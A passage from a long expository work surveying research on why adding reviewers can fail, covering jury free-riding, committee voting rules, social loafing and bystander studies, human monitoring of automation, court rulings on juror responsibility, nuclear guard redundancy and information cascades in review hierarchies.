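Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, rework Mukhopadhaya's model for signals that are right 75% of the time and cost a tenth of the value of a correct verdict. Mukhopadhaya assumed that a jury gets nothing if no juror pays attention. On that assumption, accuracy peaks at three jurors, with about 78% of verdicts correct. On the more plausible assumption that an inattentive jury tosses a coin and is right half the time, accuracy falls from 75% with one juror to about 71% with three, and keeps falling up to twelve. Once Bag and colleagues subtract the cost of attention, a single juror is best on either assumption.

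A second juror is worth much less here than a second examiner in the signing game. If the two jurors' signals agree, the second doesn't change the verdict, and if they disagree, the jury is back to a coin toss. A second examiner who finds a flaw settles the matter, because examiners in that game never raise false alarms.

Bag and colleagues also find equilibria in which only some jurors are ever attentive, so accuracy stops falling as the jury grows. But jurors disagree about which equilibrium is best. Those who are never attentive want the number of attentive jurors that gives the most accurate verdicts, while the others want to share the work with as many jurors as possible, even if accuracy suffers. So a jury left to itself may not settle on assigned roles.

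Inattentive jurors do more damage if they have to vote. *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2015) bases a laboratory experiment on a model in which members who haven't bought a signal vote at random. In the model, with the same accuracy and cost as in the jury example, a lone member buys the signal and is right 75% of the time. In a group of three, each member buys it 89% of the time, and the majority is right 81% of the time. In a group of five, nobody buys it and the group is right half the time, because a vote is decisive at most 37.5% of the time and the signal is therefore worth slightly less than it costs. Review collapses completely because uninformed votes can cancel out informed ones, whereas in the signing game an uninformed signature can't outvote an objection.

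### Agencies with their own aims

So far the reviewers have all wanted the same result and disagreed only over who should do the work. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) considers a political principal who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies may want a different policy from the principal, and they choose their own policies or levels of effort. Ting finds that several agencies can serve the principal better than one when their preferences differ from the principal's. If even one agency has preferences close to the principal's, the benefit is smaller, and collective action problems can make several agencies less effective than one.

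Ting's result qualifies the case for small groups. A second office may be worth having because the first has its own agenda, even if both free-ride to some extent. But the principal may not need a second office if it can threaten to take the task away from the first.

### How much an oversized committee loses

Koriyama and Szentes reply that having too many members usually does little harm. In their model, members share the same interests, and each can choose to gather evidence at a fixed cost. They then pool what they have learned and make the best decision it allows. Each new member improves the outcome up to the largest size at which everyone gathers evidence, and the best committee has either that many members or one more. If a committee is larger than the best size, even its worst equilibrium gives higher total welfare than a committee two members smaller than the best size.

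In their numerical example, the decision affects 100 people and the best committee has 12 members, but a committee of all 100 would still do better than a committee of ten. An organisation that doesn't know the right size would do better to err on the large side, because a committee that is far too small does much worse than one that is far too large.

This guarantee is reassuring when the best committee has a dozen members, but not when it has two. A committee two members smaller would then have no one on it, so the theorem shows only that a crowd is better than no review. In the signing game, a crowd loses nearly all the benefit of the second reviewer.

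The proof also assumes that the value of each further piece of evidence falls quickly and in a regular way. Koriyama and Szentes show that signals with a bell-shaped error meet this condition if they are precise enough, but yes-or-no signals never do. They argue that committee members can usually convey how strong their evidence is. That seems right for a committee that deliberates, but less so for reviewers who only add a signature.

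Koriyama and Szentes also defend their assumption of a fixed cost. Martinelli (2006) showed that if paying a tiny amount of attention takes almost no effort, each voter in a very large group pays a little attention and the group is almost always right. They reply that even a juror who learns very little has to sit through the trial. Much reviewing is probably similar, because the reviewer has to open the file and understand the case before noticing anything.

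### Voting rules that encourage effort

Changing the number of votes needed is another way to affect effort. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) models identical members who gather costly information and then vote. In this model, a rule requiring a large majority or unanimity to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough, whatever the members' preferences and the cost of information.

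A member's vote has to matter often enough to justify the effort of informing it. If a group of six needs unanimity to approve an item, the sixth member's vote matters only when the other five all approve. When half the items are good and everyone votes by their signals, this happens 8.5% of the time if signals are right 70% of the time, and 39% of the time if they are right 95% of the time. With poor signals, somebody else almost always objects, so another informed opinion is rarely worth the effort.

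*Endogenous competence and a limit to the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (McCannon and Walker, 2016) is more favourable to supermajority rules. It finds that these rules encourage members to improve their accuracy through effort, although free-riding still reduces the value of a larger group. *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao, 2019) adds members who lean towards different decisions. Requiring more votes for one decision favours the other, so members who already lean towards the favoured decision have less reason to inform themselves, and total information can fall. Zhao still finds that unanimity is best when the designer can choose the members as well as the rule, but an organisation that adds a unanimity requirement to an existing panel can't count on that result.

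### Committing to a stricter standard

Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, proposes a remedy that doesn't require anyone to observe reviewers' effort. The group commits to choosing the option it favours only when the evidence for it is stronger than would otherwise be needed. A group that leans towards approval would therefore refuse some items that the evidence alone would justify approving.

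Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, explain why a higher standard for approval restores effort. A group that leans strongly towards approval will probably approve whatever its members find, so they gain little from reviewing carefully. A higher standard makes the group more likely to refuse a good item, which is the error it most wants to avoid. Careful review then prevents more of these errors, so each member has a stronger reason to do it.

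Suppose the members' combined evidence averages 1 for good items and 0 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Two-thirds of items are good, and wrongly approving an item is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. To minimize its expected loss from errors given this evidence, the group should approve any item that scores above −0.19. If it commits to a cut-off of 0 instead, that loss rises by about 1% if the quality of the evidence stays the same, but a small improvement in the evidence becomes worth 24% more to each member.

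Moving the cut-off slightly away from its best level does little harm, because the harm from more errors of one kind is almost offset by the benefit of fewer errors of the other. The gain in effort is proportionally larger, so some extra strictness is always worthwhile, though too much eventually weakens the incentive again. Li and Suen find that the best amount of extra strictness grows with the size of the committee, because free-riding gets worse in larger groups.

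Li's rule is strict only towards the option that the group already favours. By the same reasoning, a panel inclined to refuse nearly everything should make approval easier. The rule is also consistent with the finding that reviewers in a hierarchy should lower their own cut-offs when reading takes no effort, because that finding concerns each reviewer's private standard, while the rule applies to the evidence of the whole group.

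The commitment is hard to keep, because once the members have done the work, an item with evidence of −0.1 is worth approving and everybody would prefer to make an exception. Members who expect the exception have no extra reason to work. A written rule that the panel can't waive would help.

Li and Suen suggest that the high standard of proof in criminal trials fits the theory, since criminal juries are typically larger than civil ones and so suffer more from free-riding. This is weak evidence, because the fear of convicting an innocent person explains the standard at least as well. *Information Acquisition in Committees*, by Gerardi and Yariv, offers better theoretical support and considers a much wider range of decision rules. According to Li and Suen, it finds that the best rule generally departs from what the evidence alone would recommend, because the departure gives members a reason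 to gather evidence. The paper also shows that the best committee size can grow or shrink as members' signals become more accurate.

### Evidence from applicants and shared tests

Recent theory also considers cases where reviewers don't have to gather all the information themselves. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, adds a lobbyist who wants a policy enacted whether or not it is good, and who can run a public test of it at no cost. Committee members can then pay for further information before voting. Akkar proves that the best arrangement is to let the member who would demand the most certainty before approving decide alone. This rule is at least as likely as any other simultaneous voting rule to pass a good policy and to block a bad one, and no member pays more for information under it.

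The lobbyist knows that this member will investigate unless the public evidence is convincing, so the lobbyist supplies enough evidence to make an investigation unnecessary. Suppose the policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the member will approve it without investigating if she is at least 90% sure it is good. The lobbyist's best test always passes a good policy and passes a bad one 11% of the time, which leaves the member 90% sure after a pass. If a member who needed to be only 80% sure decided instead, 25% of bad policies would pass.

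Akkar's result is a strong argument for making one demanding reviewer responsible when an applicant can produce the evidence. The argument depends on the applicant reporting the test honestly, even if the result is bad. An applicant who could hide failures or make results look better than they were could mislead the single reviewer, and nobody else would be there to correct the mistake.

*The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) studies groups that vote on whether to obtain information that every member will see, such as the results of a pilot project. No member can leave the cost to others, but the group may still obtain too little information because each member has to consider what the others will do with it.

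Figueroa and colleagues show that group members value information more than they would alone when the group disagrees before receiving it, and less when the group will disagree afterwards. In one of their examples, Jane would pay 0.5 to learn whether a change is good or bad if she were deciding alone. In a group with two people who would support the change even when it is bad for her, she would pay nothing, because the information can't alter the outcome. She would pay 3 in another group, where the other two would reject the change without further information, but one of them would agree with her whatever the information showed.

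An experiment tested this with students at a Colombian university, each grouped with two computer players programmed to maximise their own payoffs. The students behaved as predicted when the information could change their own preferred choice, but the results were inconclusive when it couldn't. So a review panel may refuse to order another test because some members expect the others to draw the wrong conclusion from it, rather than because the panel is lazy.

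### How much people free-ride in experiments

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the free-rider prediction by varying the size of the group and the cost and accuracy of the information participants could buy. In most conditions, participants bought more information than the theory predicts. Free-riding was weak enough that larger groups generally did better, although the theory predicts that they would do worse.

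They consider several explanations. Participants may have treated the task as a private decision and ignored what others would do, or responded to the incentives with some random error. They may also have disliked risk or misjudged which answer was more likely. Behaviour came closest to the theory when signals were perfectly accurate, so uncertainty about the quality of other people's information may partly explain why participants bought too much information themselves.

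This is good evidence against assuming that people free-ride as much as a calculation predicts. It may still understate the problem in ordinary review work. A participant is certain to get a signal after making one small payment, whereas a reviewer has to stay attentive through a long series of items, nearly all of them fine, and can stop at any point without anyone noticing.

*Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that gather costly information over time and must decide when to stop. Average accuracy was close to the theoretical prediction, but it declined the longer participants kept gathering information. Groups using majority rule decided faster but less accurately than groups requiring unanimity, and their welfare was lower. In an earlier version, *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, participants also chose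 the amount of information in advance, and when they did, they collected too much.

The over-collection agrees with what Bhattacharya and colleagues found. The haste under majority rule probably has little to do with free-riding, because in the model behind the sequential experiment, a group learns by delaying its decision, and the delay costs every member. A majority can stop the search while some members still have doubts, but under unanimity the search continues until the most cautious member is satisfied.

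## Diffusion of responsibility among people who share a check

People in experiments free-ride less than the theory predicts, so those who do put in less effort may have a reason other than calculation. One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less personally accountable for a result because others share the task.

A free-rider skips a check after deciding that it isn't worth the effort. Someone who feels less responsible may skip it even when it is worth the effort, because they would share responsibility for a missed flaw. Psychologists use the term social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a group than they would alone. Either free-riding or a weaker sense of responsibility can cause loafing, so an experimenter who observes it still has to work out why people did less.

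An organisation could distinguish free-riding from diffusion of responsibility by having a trainee examine the same items as a reviewer for practice. Everyone would know that nobody will act on the trainee's verdict. If examining an item was worth ten times the effort to the reviewer before, it still is, so a free-rider would keep examining. A reviewer who relaxes anyway probably feels less answerable. Alternatively, the organisation could keep one person solely and publicly answerable while a reliable machine catches almost every flaw that person misses. A free-rider would then stop examining, but someone motivated by responsibility would continue.

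Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) measured the feeling directly in *Beyond Self-Serving Bias*. Participants acted to take a smaller loss instead of a larger one, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside another player who could also have acted. They felt less control over the outcome when the other player was present, even though it was always obvious who had caused it. So the feeling seems real and doesn't depend on confusion about who did what. The experiment didn't measure how carefully people check work.

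### Bystanders and loafers

John Darley and Bibb Latané introduced the idea of diffusion of responsibility in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom, then played a recording in which one speaker appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The students couldn't see or hear how the others reacted, so they weren't copying people who stayed calm.

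As the number of listeners grows, the chance that someone helps falls less than these figures suggest. If each of five listeners independently has a 31% chance of going for help, at least one of them goes 84% of the time. With two listeners at 62%, it is 86%. The extra listeners roughly made up for each one's reluctance, but an organisation that pays five reviewers would get little for the extra money if they behaved the same way. The experiment also doesn't separate diffused responsibility from free-riding, because a student who expected four others to go could also have deliberately left the job to them.

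Later research suggests that the effect is smaller and more dependent on circumstances. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) pooled 105 estimates and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average, and by less in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present. This is consistent with the 1968 result, because the chance that at least one person helps can rise with the size of the crowd even if each person is less likely to help.

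Research on loafing covers ordinary work, which is closer to review. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked blindfolded students wearing headphones to shout as loudly as they could. Students who wrongly believed that one other person was shouting with them produced 82% of the sound they made alone. When they wrongly believed that five others were shouting, they produced 74%, so most of the loss came with the first supposed companion.

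*Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 such studies and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, which would place a typical person working in a group at about the 33rd percentile of people working alone. People loafed more when nobody could evaluate individual contributions, the task seemed unimportant, they expected their co-workers to do well, or one member's contribution duplicated another's. A routine second signature after a competent colleague's often meets all four conditions.

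People on average work less hard in groups, but Weber and Hertel (2007), in a meta-analysis of motivation gains, found that weaker members often work harder in a group than alone. Laboratory conditions may also distort the size of the average effect. Participants usually work with strangers on tasks that mean little to them, which encourages loafing, but they also suspect that somebody is watching, which discourages it.

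Karau and Williams explain loafing by proposing that people work on a shared task to the extent that they expect their effort to help bring about something they value. That is close to the free-rider's calculation, so the effect size of 0.44 can't be attributed to diffused responsibility alone.

### Two people watching one machine

The closest laboratory match to shared review is research by Dietrich Manzey and others at the Technische Universität Berlin on people who monitor an automated system. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Besides doing two other jobs, they watched an automated system diagnose the state of reaction chambers. They could check each of its 144 diagnoses by opening two readings.

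Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner behind a partition at the next desk was monitoring the same diagnoses. They knew that a check by either partner would count for both and that only the team's performance mattered.

People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, but the difference from 112 was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person.

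That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. If two people had each checked as much as a lone participant, and chosen independently which diagnoses to check, together they would have covered about 137. Adding the second person therefore produced about half the expected gain, and an experiment with 36 participants could easily fail to detect a gain of that size.

More worryingly, lone participants checked slightly more as the session went on, while participants with a partner checked slightly less. Pairs started with a lead but lost most of it within the first two of twelve blocks. The automation made no errors, so participants never learned that a skipped check could matter. Reviewers who handle long runs of good items are in much the same position.

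Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found that participants who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less than those working alone and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Participants who had a partner but expected individual feedback on their monitoring loafed less than those who had a partner and expected none. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two further experiments with the same three arrangements. Without individual feedback, people with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When people with a partner expected individual feedback, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs outperformed individuals.

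So a second monitor can add real value. But these results don't settle why people loafed, because the prospect of feedback both makes people feel more answerable and gives calculating people something to lose.

The participants' own reports don't favour diffusion either. In the 2016 experiment, people with a partner knew that they shared responsibility for the monitoring. Their median agreement that they were solely responsible was 1.5 on a four-point scale, compared with 4 for people working alone. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in their reported motivation or sense of liability. Perhaps people with a partner didn't notice a change in their feelings, or didn't want to admit to one. They may also have simply judged that fewer checks would do.

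*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot that had already marked the defects it found. Late in the session, the robot missed five defects. Participants who worked after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and those who worked alone found 4.2. The evidence is modest, as the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test. Both groups spent about the same time on each board, so timing the inspections would not have revealed the difference. They also uncovered about the same area and felt equally responsible. The researchers suggest that people who worked after the robot looked at the boards without fully processing what they saw. These participants could also see the robot's marks, so deference to its verdict may explain part of the result.

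Some people who share a check don't loaf. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied inspectors who evaluated data from tests that look for defects in engineering components without damaging them. Those who believed that a second person would repeat their work put in as much effort as those working alone. In a separate experiment, second inspectors did better if they heard that the first was highly experienced, although Bertović had expected them to relax.

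Bertović mentions social compensation and limitations of the method as possible explanations for the second inspectors' improvement. Social compensation means working harder in a group to make up for others. Williams and Karau demonstrated it in 1991 with people who cared about the task and expected their co-workers to do badly. It explains extra effort alongside a weak partner better than alongside an experienced one, so the improvement remains hard to explain. A free-rider would also work harder alongside a weak partner, because the partner would leave more flaws to find.

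### Naming one reviewer

If people slacken because nobody in particular has to act, naming one person should help. Rigby et al. (2025) tested this at Meta, where another engineer has to review each code change before it goes live. Code authors often send a change to a whole team, and the researchers suspected that such changes waited longer because each member left them to the others. In a randomized experiment with about 12,500 code authors in spring 2023, they took changes assigned only to a team and added one named reviewer, picked at random from the three that Meta's recommendation software ranked highest. The changes got reviewed much sooner.

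This experiment is the best evidence from real work that naming a person makes a difference, because it was large and random assignment rules out the possibility that authors named individuals only for easy changes. But the evidence concerns speed, and a named reviewer who approves a change within an hour may have read it less carefully than a team member would have days later. The software also picked people likely to know the code, so some of the gain may come from choosing suitable reviewers rather than from naming them.

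The experiment also doesn't show that the engineers felt less responsible. Ten engineers who all want the change reviewed, but have better things to do, would delay for purely calculated reasons. In the game where examining takes effort, naming two examiners also solved the problem, even though the game doesn't include feelings. A manager hardly needs to know which explanation is right, because naming someone helps under both.

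Naming a reviewer can overload experts, though. At Meta, a few engineers already did a large share of the reviewing, and recommendation software tends to pick the same experts. An expert who gets every difficult change may end up skimming them for lack of time. In a separate experiment with about 28,000 authors, Rigby et al. tried to spread the work more evenly, with mixed results.

A name on a form isn't enough if nobody can tell what the person did. Nurses who double-check medicines on hospital wards each sign, but the chart doesn't record whether the second nurse calculated the dose. In the Berlin experiments, people kept up their effort when they expected somebody to measure and report their individual checking.

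### Jurors who hear about the appeal

In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the United States Supreme Court considered a death sentence imposed by jurors who had been told that another court would review their decision. Bobby Caldwell had killed a shopkeeper during a robbery, and the jury had to choose between life imprisonment and death. His lawyers stressed how grave the choice was. The prosecutor called this unfair and told the jurors that "your decision is not the final decision," because the state's supreme court would review it automatically. The trial judge overruled an objection and agreed that the jurors should know this.

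The Supreme Court threw out the sentence by five votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a death sentence cannot rest on the decision of jurors who have come to believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere.

Part of Marshall's reasoning was that appeal judges don't see the defendant or hear the witnesses, and generally presume that the jury chose correctly. If jurors leave the decision to the judges, and the judges defer to the jurors, the state may execute someone even though nobody decided that death was the right punishment. In the pivotal model, such a court upholds deserved and undeserved death sentences at nearly the same rate. The ratio q1 ÷ q2 is close to 1, so the court's review gives jurors no reason to lower their standard.

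Marshall also pointed out that a life sentence would not go up for review, so jurors could pass the decision on only by voting for death. Some might vote for death to express their outrage, trusting the judges to correct them if they had gone too far. If the jury was divided, those who favoured death could use the prospect of an appeal to persuade the reluctant jurors. The jury is like the first reviewer in a hierarchy, where a death sentence counts as approval.

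All this is reasoning about how jurors would probably behave, without measurements of how they did. The Court didn't find that Caldwell's jurors had taken their task lightly. It held that it could not say the prosecutor's remarks had no effect, which was enough to vacate a death sentence. This seems right as a legal standard, but it makes the case weak evidence about how often jurors take less care.

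Later decisions narrowed the ruling. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote Marshall needed for a majority, had objected to the remarks because they were misleading, but she did not think the Constitution ruled out giving jurors accurate information about appeals. In *Darden v. Wainwright* (1986), the Court limited *Caldwell* to comments that mislead jurors about their role in a way that lets them feel less responsible than they should. *Dugger v. Adams* (1989) requires the defendant to show that the remarks misdescribed the jury's role under local law. In *Sawyer v. Smith* (1990), the Court refused to apply *Caldwell* to prisoners whose convictions had become final before *Caldwell* was decided.

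*Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994) shows how much the narrower rule leaves out. The jurors learned that another jury had already sentenced John Romano to death for a different murder. They could easily have concluded that their verdict would change little. But the information was accurate at the time and didn't misdescribe their role, so the Court upheld the sentence, five to four.

The law therefore forbids false statements that reduce a juror's sense of responsibility but allows true ones that may have the same effect. This makes some sense if jurors deliberately adjust their standard to account for the later review, because an accurate description helps them set it correctly, but less if merely hearing about another decision-maker makes people feel less answerable, whatever that decision-maker really does.

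For decades, Florida judges correctly told juries that a recommendation of death was only advisory. *Hurst v. Florida* (2016) then held that a jury, not a judge, must find the facts needed for a death sentence. Florida's highest court let many older sentences stand where the jury's recommendation had been unanimous. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the court gave this unanimity too much weight, because those jurors had believed somebody else would make the final decision.

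### More guards, less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. An extra guard might be working for the terrorists, managers who feel safer might take on more dangerous activities, and guards might shirk because they rely on one another.

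To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards are then 60% effective each, and the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the pair is 84% effective. A third guard lowers the total slightly, and with six guards, each is completely ineffective.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that it is a mistake to treat guards as machine parts that don't affect each other, but showed that the collapse depends on subtracting a fixed 15 points for each extra guard. The results are very different if each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95.

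| Guards | Minus 15 points per extra guard | Times 0.85 per extra guard | Times 0.95 per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think the force is useless. This is a reasonable argument against a total collapse, but even so, with the multiplier of 0.85, fourteen guards are slightly less effective than one.

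Neither Sagan nor Bunn had measurements of guards, and Bunn notes that no public data exist on how strong these effects are. The 2016 Berlin experiment on loafing offers some indirect evidence, since people checked 78% of diagnoses when alone and 59% with a partner. That 19-point drop is larger than the 15 points Sagan assumed, so his figure for the second guard was plausible.

His conclusion depends on what happens after that, and the evidence on that point is against him. Latané's students shouted at 82% of their solo strength with one companion and at 74% with five. If guards followed the same pattern, six of them would each be about 56% effective, and together they would stop 99% of attacks. The students who heard the seizure held back much more as the group grew, but the chance that at least one of five would help was still about the same as the chance that a lone student would. The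 shouting results support adding guards and the seizure results suggest that it achieves nothing, but neither shows security falling sharply. Both come from unarmed, untrained students, so the comparison is only an analogy.

Bunn adds that guards may become more effective in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force also has enough guards to post two people wherever a single traitor could cause a disaster.

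Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security. A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying, but one guard may be unable to hold off a squad of attackers. Any one reviewer can find a flaw, however, so Sagan's arithmetic suits people checking documents better than it suits the guards he wrote about. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

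John Carroll, who studies organisations at MIT, took a more sympathetic view in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004). According to Ghaffarzadegan, Carroll held that redundancy's most important effect is to make people feel safe, and that real safety depends on how people operate a system as well as how engineers design it. This fits the hospital double-checks, which were rarely independent. But the claim, when applied to nuclear guards, rests on general knowledge of organisations, not a measured effect.

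*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) turned Sagan's three arguments into a computer simulation. Managers in the model hire guards until they believe security has reached the desired level. Shirking made the guard force inefficient, so managers had to hire more guards to reach the same level of security. The extra hiring worsened the danger from infiltrators, but shirking alone did not make security collapse.

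In the conference version, Ghaffarzadegan assumes that a facility needs ten fully effective guards, and that each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% with twelve guards, 60% with fifteen and 55% with twenty, but never lower. Twelve guards then do the work of only 8.4, so adding two to the original ten makes the facility less secure. Because effectiveness stops falling, hiring enough additional guards always makes up the loss, and about seventeen match the original ten. Sagan's version has no such floor, so further hiring makes things worse. The simulation shows what follows from each assumption, but not which is true of real guards.

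Cheng derives a similar warning about redundancy by assuming only that people calculate how much effort to make. So even if a guard force did become less reliable as it grew, that would not show that its members felt less responsible.

Bunn suggests collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already have to undergo. Researchers could compare how well guard forces of different sizes perform. But the guards know when a test is taking place, and he expects them to shirk less during it.

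## Copying earlier verdicts

A reviewer who works hard and feels fully responsible may still approve an item that looks bad because somebody else has already approved it. A competent reviewer's approval is evidence that the item is good, so a second reviewer who wants to be right should take it into account.

Economists call it herding when people move their verdicts towards those of others. Two papers from 1992 showed that herding can turn out very badly, even among people who reason perfectly.

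In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A is slightly more likely to be better, at 51% to 49%, and each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they fall back on the 51% and also go to A. The third person knows that the second would have chosen A with either tip, so they learn nothing from that choice and are in the same position as the second person was. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

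*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this process an information cascade, in which each person rationally follows the earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Herding is a broader term that also covers people who lean towards earlier verdicts but would still change their minds given strong evidence of their own.

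In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people accept or reject something in turn, and toss a coin if the evidence is balanced. Even if each private signal is barely better than a guess, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%. But if each signal is right 70% of the time, the cascade settles on the right answer only about 75% of the time, scarcely better than the first person could do alone. A majority vote among 100 such signals would almost never be wrong.

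### Automatic approval in a hierarchy

A later reviewer in a hierarchy always knows the earlier verdict, even if the first signature is removed from the file, because only approved items arrive. People in a queue, by contrast, have to watch what those ahead of them do.

Suppose that half of the items are good, that each reviewer sees good evidence for 80% of good items and 30% of bad ones, and that approving a bad item is as harmful as refusing a good one. One approval raises the odds that an item is good from even to 2.7 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.3). If the second reviewer's own evidence is bad, the odds are multiplied by 0.2 ÷ 0.7 and fall to 0.76 to 1, so the second reviewer refuses. A second approval therefore shows that the second reviewer saw good evidence, which raises the odds to 7.1 to 1. A third reviewer with bad evidence still faces odds of 2 to 1 in the item's favour, and approves.

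| Reviewer | Odds that an arriving item is good | Odds after bad evidence | Verdict on bad evidence | Good items passed so far | Bad items passed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 1 | 0.29 to 1 | Refuse | 80% | 30% |
| Second | 2.7 to 1 | 0.76 to 1 | Refuse | 64% | 9% |
| Third | 7.1 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | Approve | 64% | 9% |
| Tenth | 7.1 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | Approve | 64% | 9% |

The third reviewer approves everything, so the fourth learns nothing from that approval, faces the same odds as the third, and approves everything too. The same is true of every later reviewer, so false approvals stay at 9% however many stages the organisation adds.

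None of these reviewers is lazy or timid. Out of 100 items, 32 good and 4.5 bad ones reach the third reviewer. A third reviewer who rejected items whenever the evidence was bad would stop about 3.2 of the bad ones, but also 6.4 of the good ones.

The later reviewers' evidence is still useful. Suppose there are ten reviewers and the last eight pool what they have seen. Their best rule is to approve if at least four of the eight have good evidence. The organisation would still pass 63% of good items, but the share of bad items it passes would fall from 9% to 1.7%. In a hierarchy, nobody can act on this combined evidence, because each reviewer has to decide using only one piece, which is too weak to justify a veto.

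The file also becomes misleading, because anyone who counts the signatures as separate judgments will be far too confident. Ten independent approvals would make the odds about 18,000 to 1 that an item is good. Ten signatures from this hierarchy leave them at 7.1 to 1, so about one approved item in eight is bad. Dasaratha and He (2020) showed in theory that when people overlook this kind of overlap, those who act first can have too much influence.

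Higher stakes delay the cascade but don't prevent it. If the harm from approving a bad item were ten times the benefit of approving a good one, the first four reviewers would have reason to act on their own evidence, but the fifth would approve regardless of theirs.

### What can break a cascade

To refuse an item that two others have genuinely approved, the third reviewer needs evidence more than 7.1 times as likely for a bad item as for a good one. Ordinary bad evidence in the example is only 3.5 times as likely, but a forged document would be enough. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that people can settle on the wrong answer for good if the strength of their private evidence has a limit. Without a limit, a wrong consensus eventually collapses, because somebody occasionally gets evidence strong enough to overturn it.

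A mistaken cascade may take a while to correct. If each later reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of finding conclusive proof against a bad item, ten more reviewers would cut false approvals from 9% to 3.1%. But they would have to keep reading, even though the third reviewer would find such proof in only about one file in 80. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if information takes effort to obtain, people gather it only until a cascade starts. So a cascade also encourages free-riding, because a reviewer who expects to approve anyway has little reason to open the file.

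Cascades are vulnerable to new public information because they rest on few real judgments. In the example, the approvals depend on only two, whether the file has three signatures or 300. A public warning that is slightly more than twice as likely for a bad item as for a good one would lead the next reviewer to once more follow their own evidence when it is unfavorable, and reject the item.

People are also less willing to follow others than the theory assumes. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid participants to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which following the earlier guesses was rational, but some participants stuck with their own draw. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. The average participant went against their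 own draw only when the odds that it was misleading were above 2 to 1. The third reviewer in the example faces almost exactly those odds, so a real person might well refuse to follow the earlier verdicts.

People who follow their own evidence instead of earlier verdicts may be underrating the verdicts rather than overrating their evidence. *Washed Out by the Crowd* (Ye, 2026) describes an experiment by Angrisani and colleagues (2021) in which participants gave roughly the right weight to their own signals but too little to other people's actions. The participants may have doubted that the others had correctly interpreted the signals they received.

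A person in Banerjee's queue who follows their own tip instead of copying others helps everyone further back, because their choice reveals the tip. But in a hierarchy, a third reviewer who ignored earlier verdicts in this way would refuse two good items for every bad one.

### Repeated refusals

In a polyarchy, an item reaches a later reviewer only if the earlier ones refused it, so reviewers may copy refusals rather than approvals. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that one journal after another turns down. A referee who learns of the earlier rejections has reason to lean towards rejecting it too. An approval cascade can't happen, because the process ends when one journal accepts the paper.

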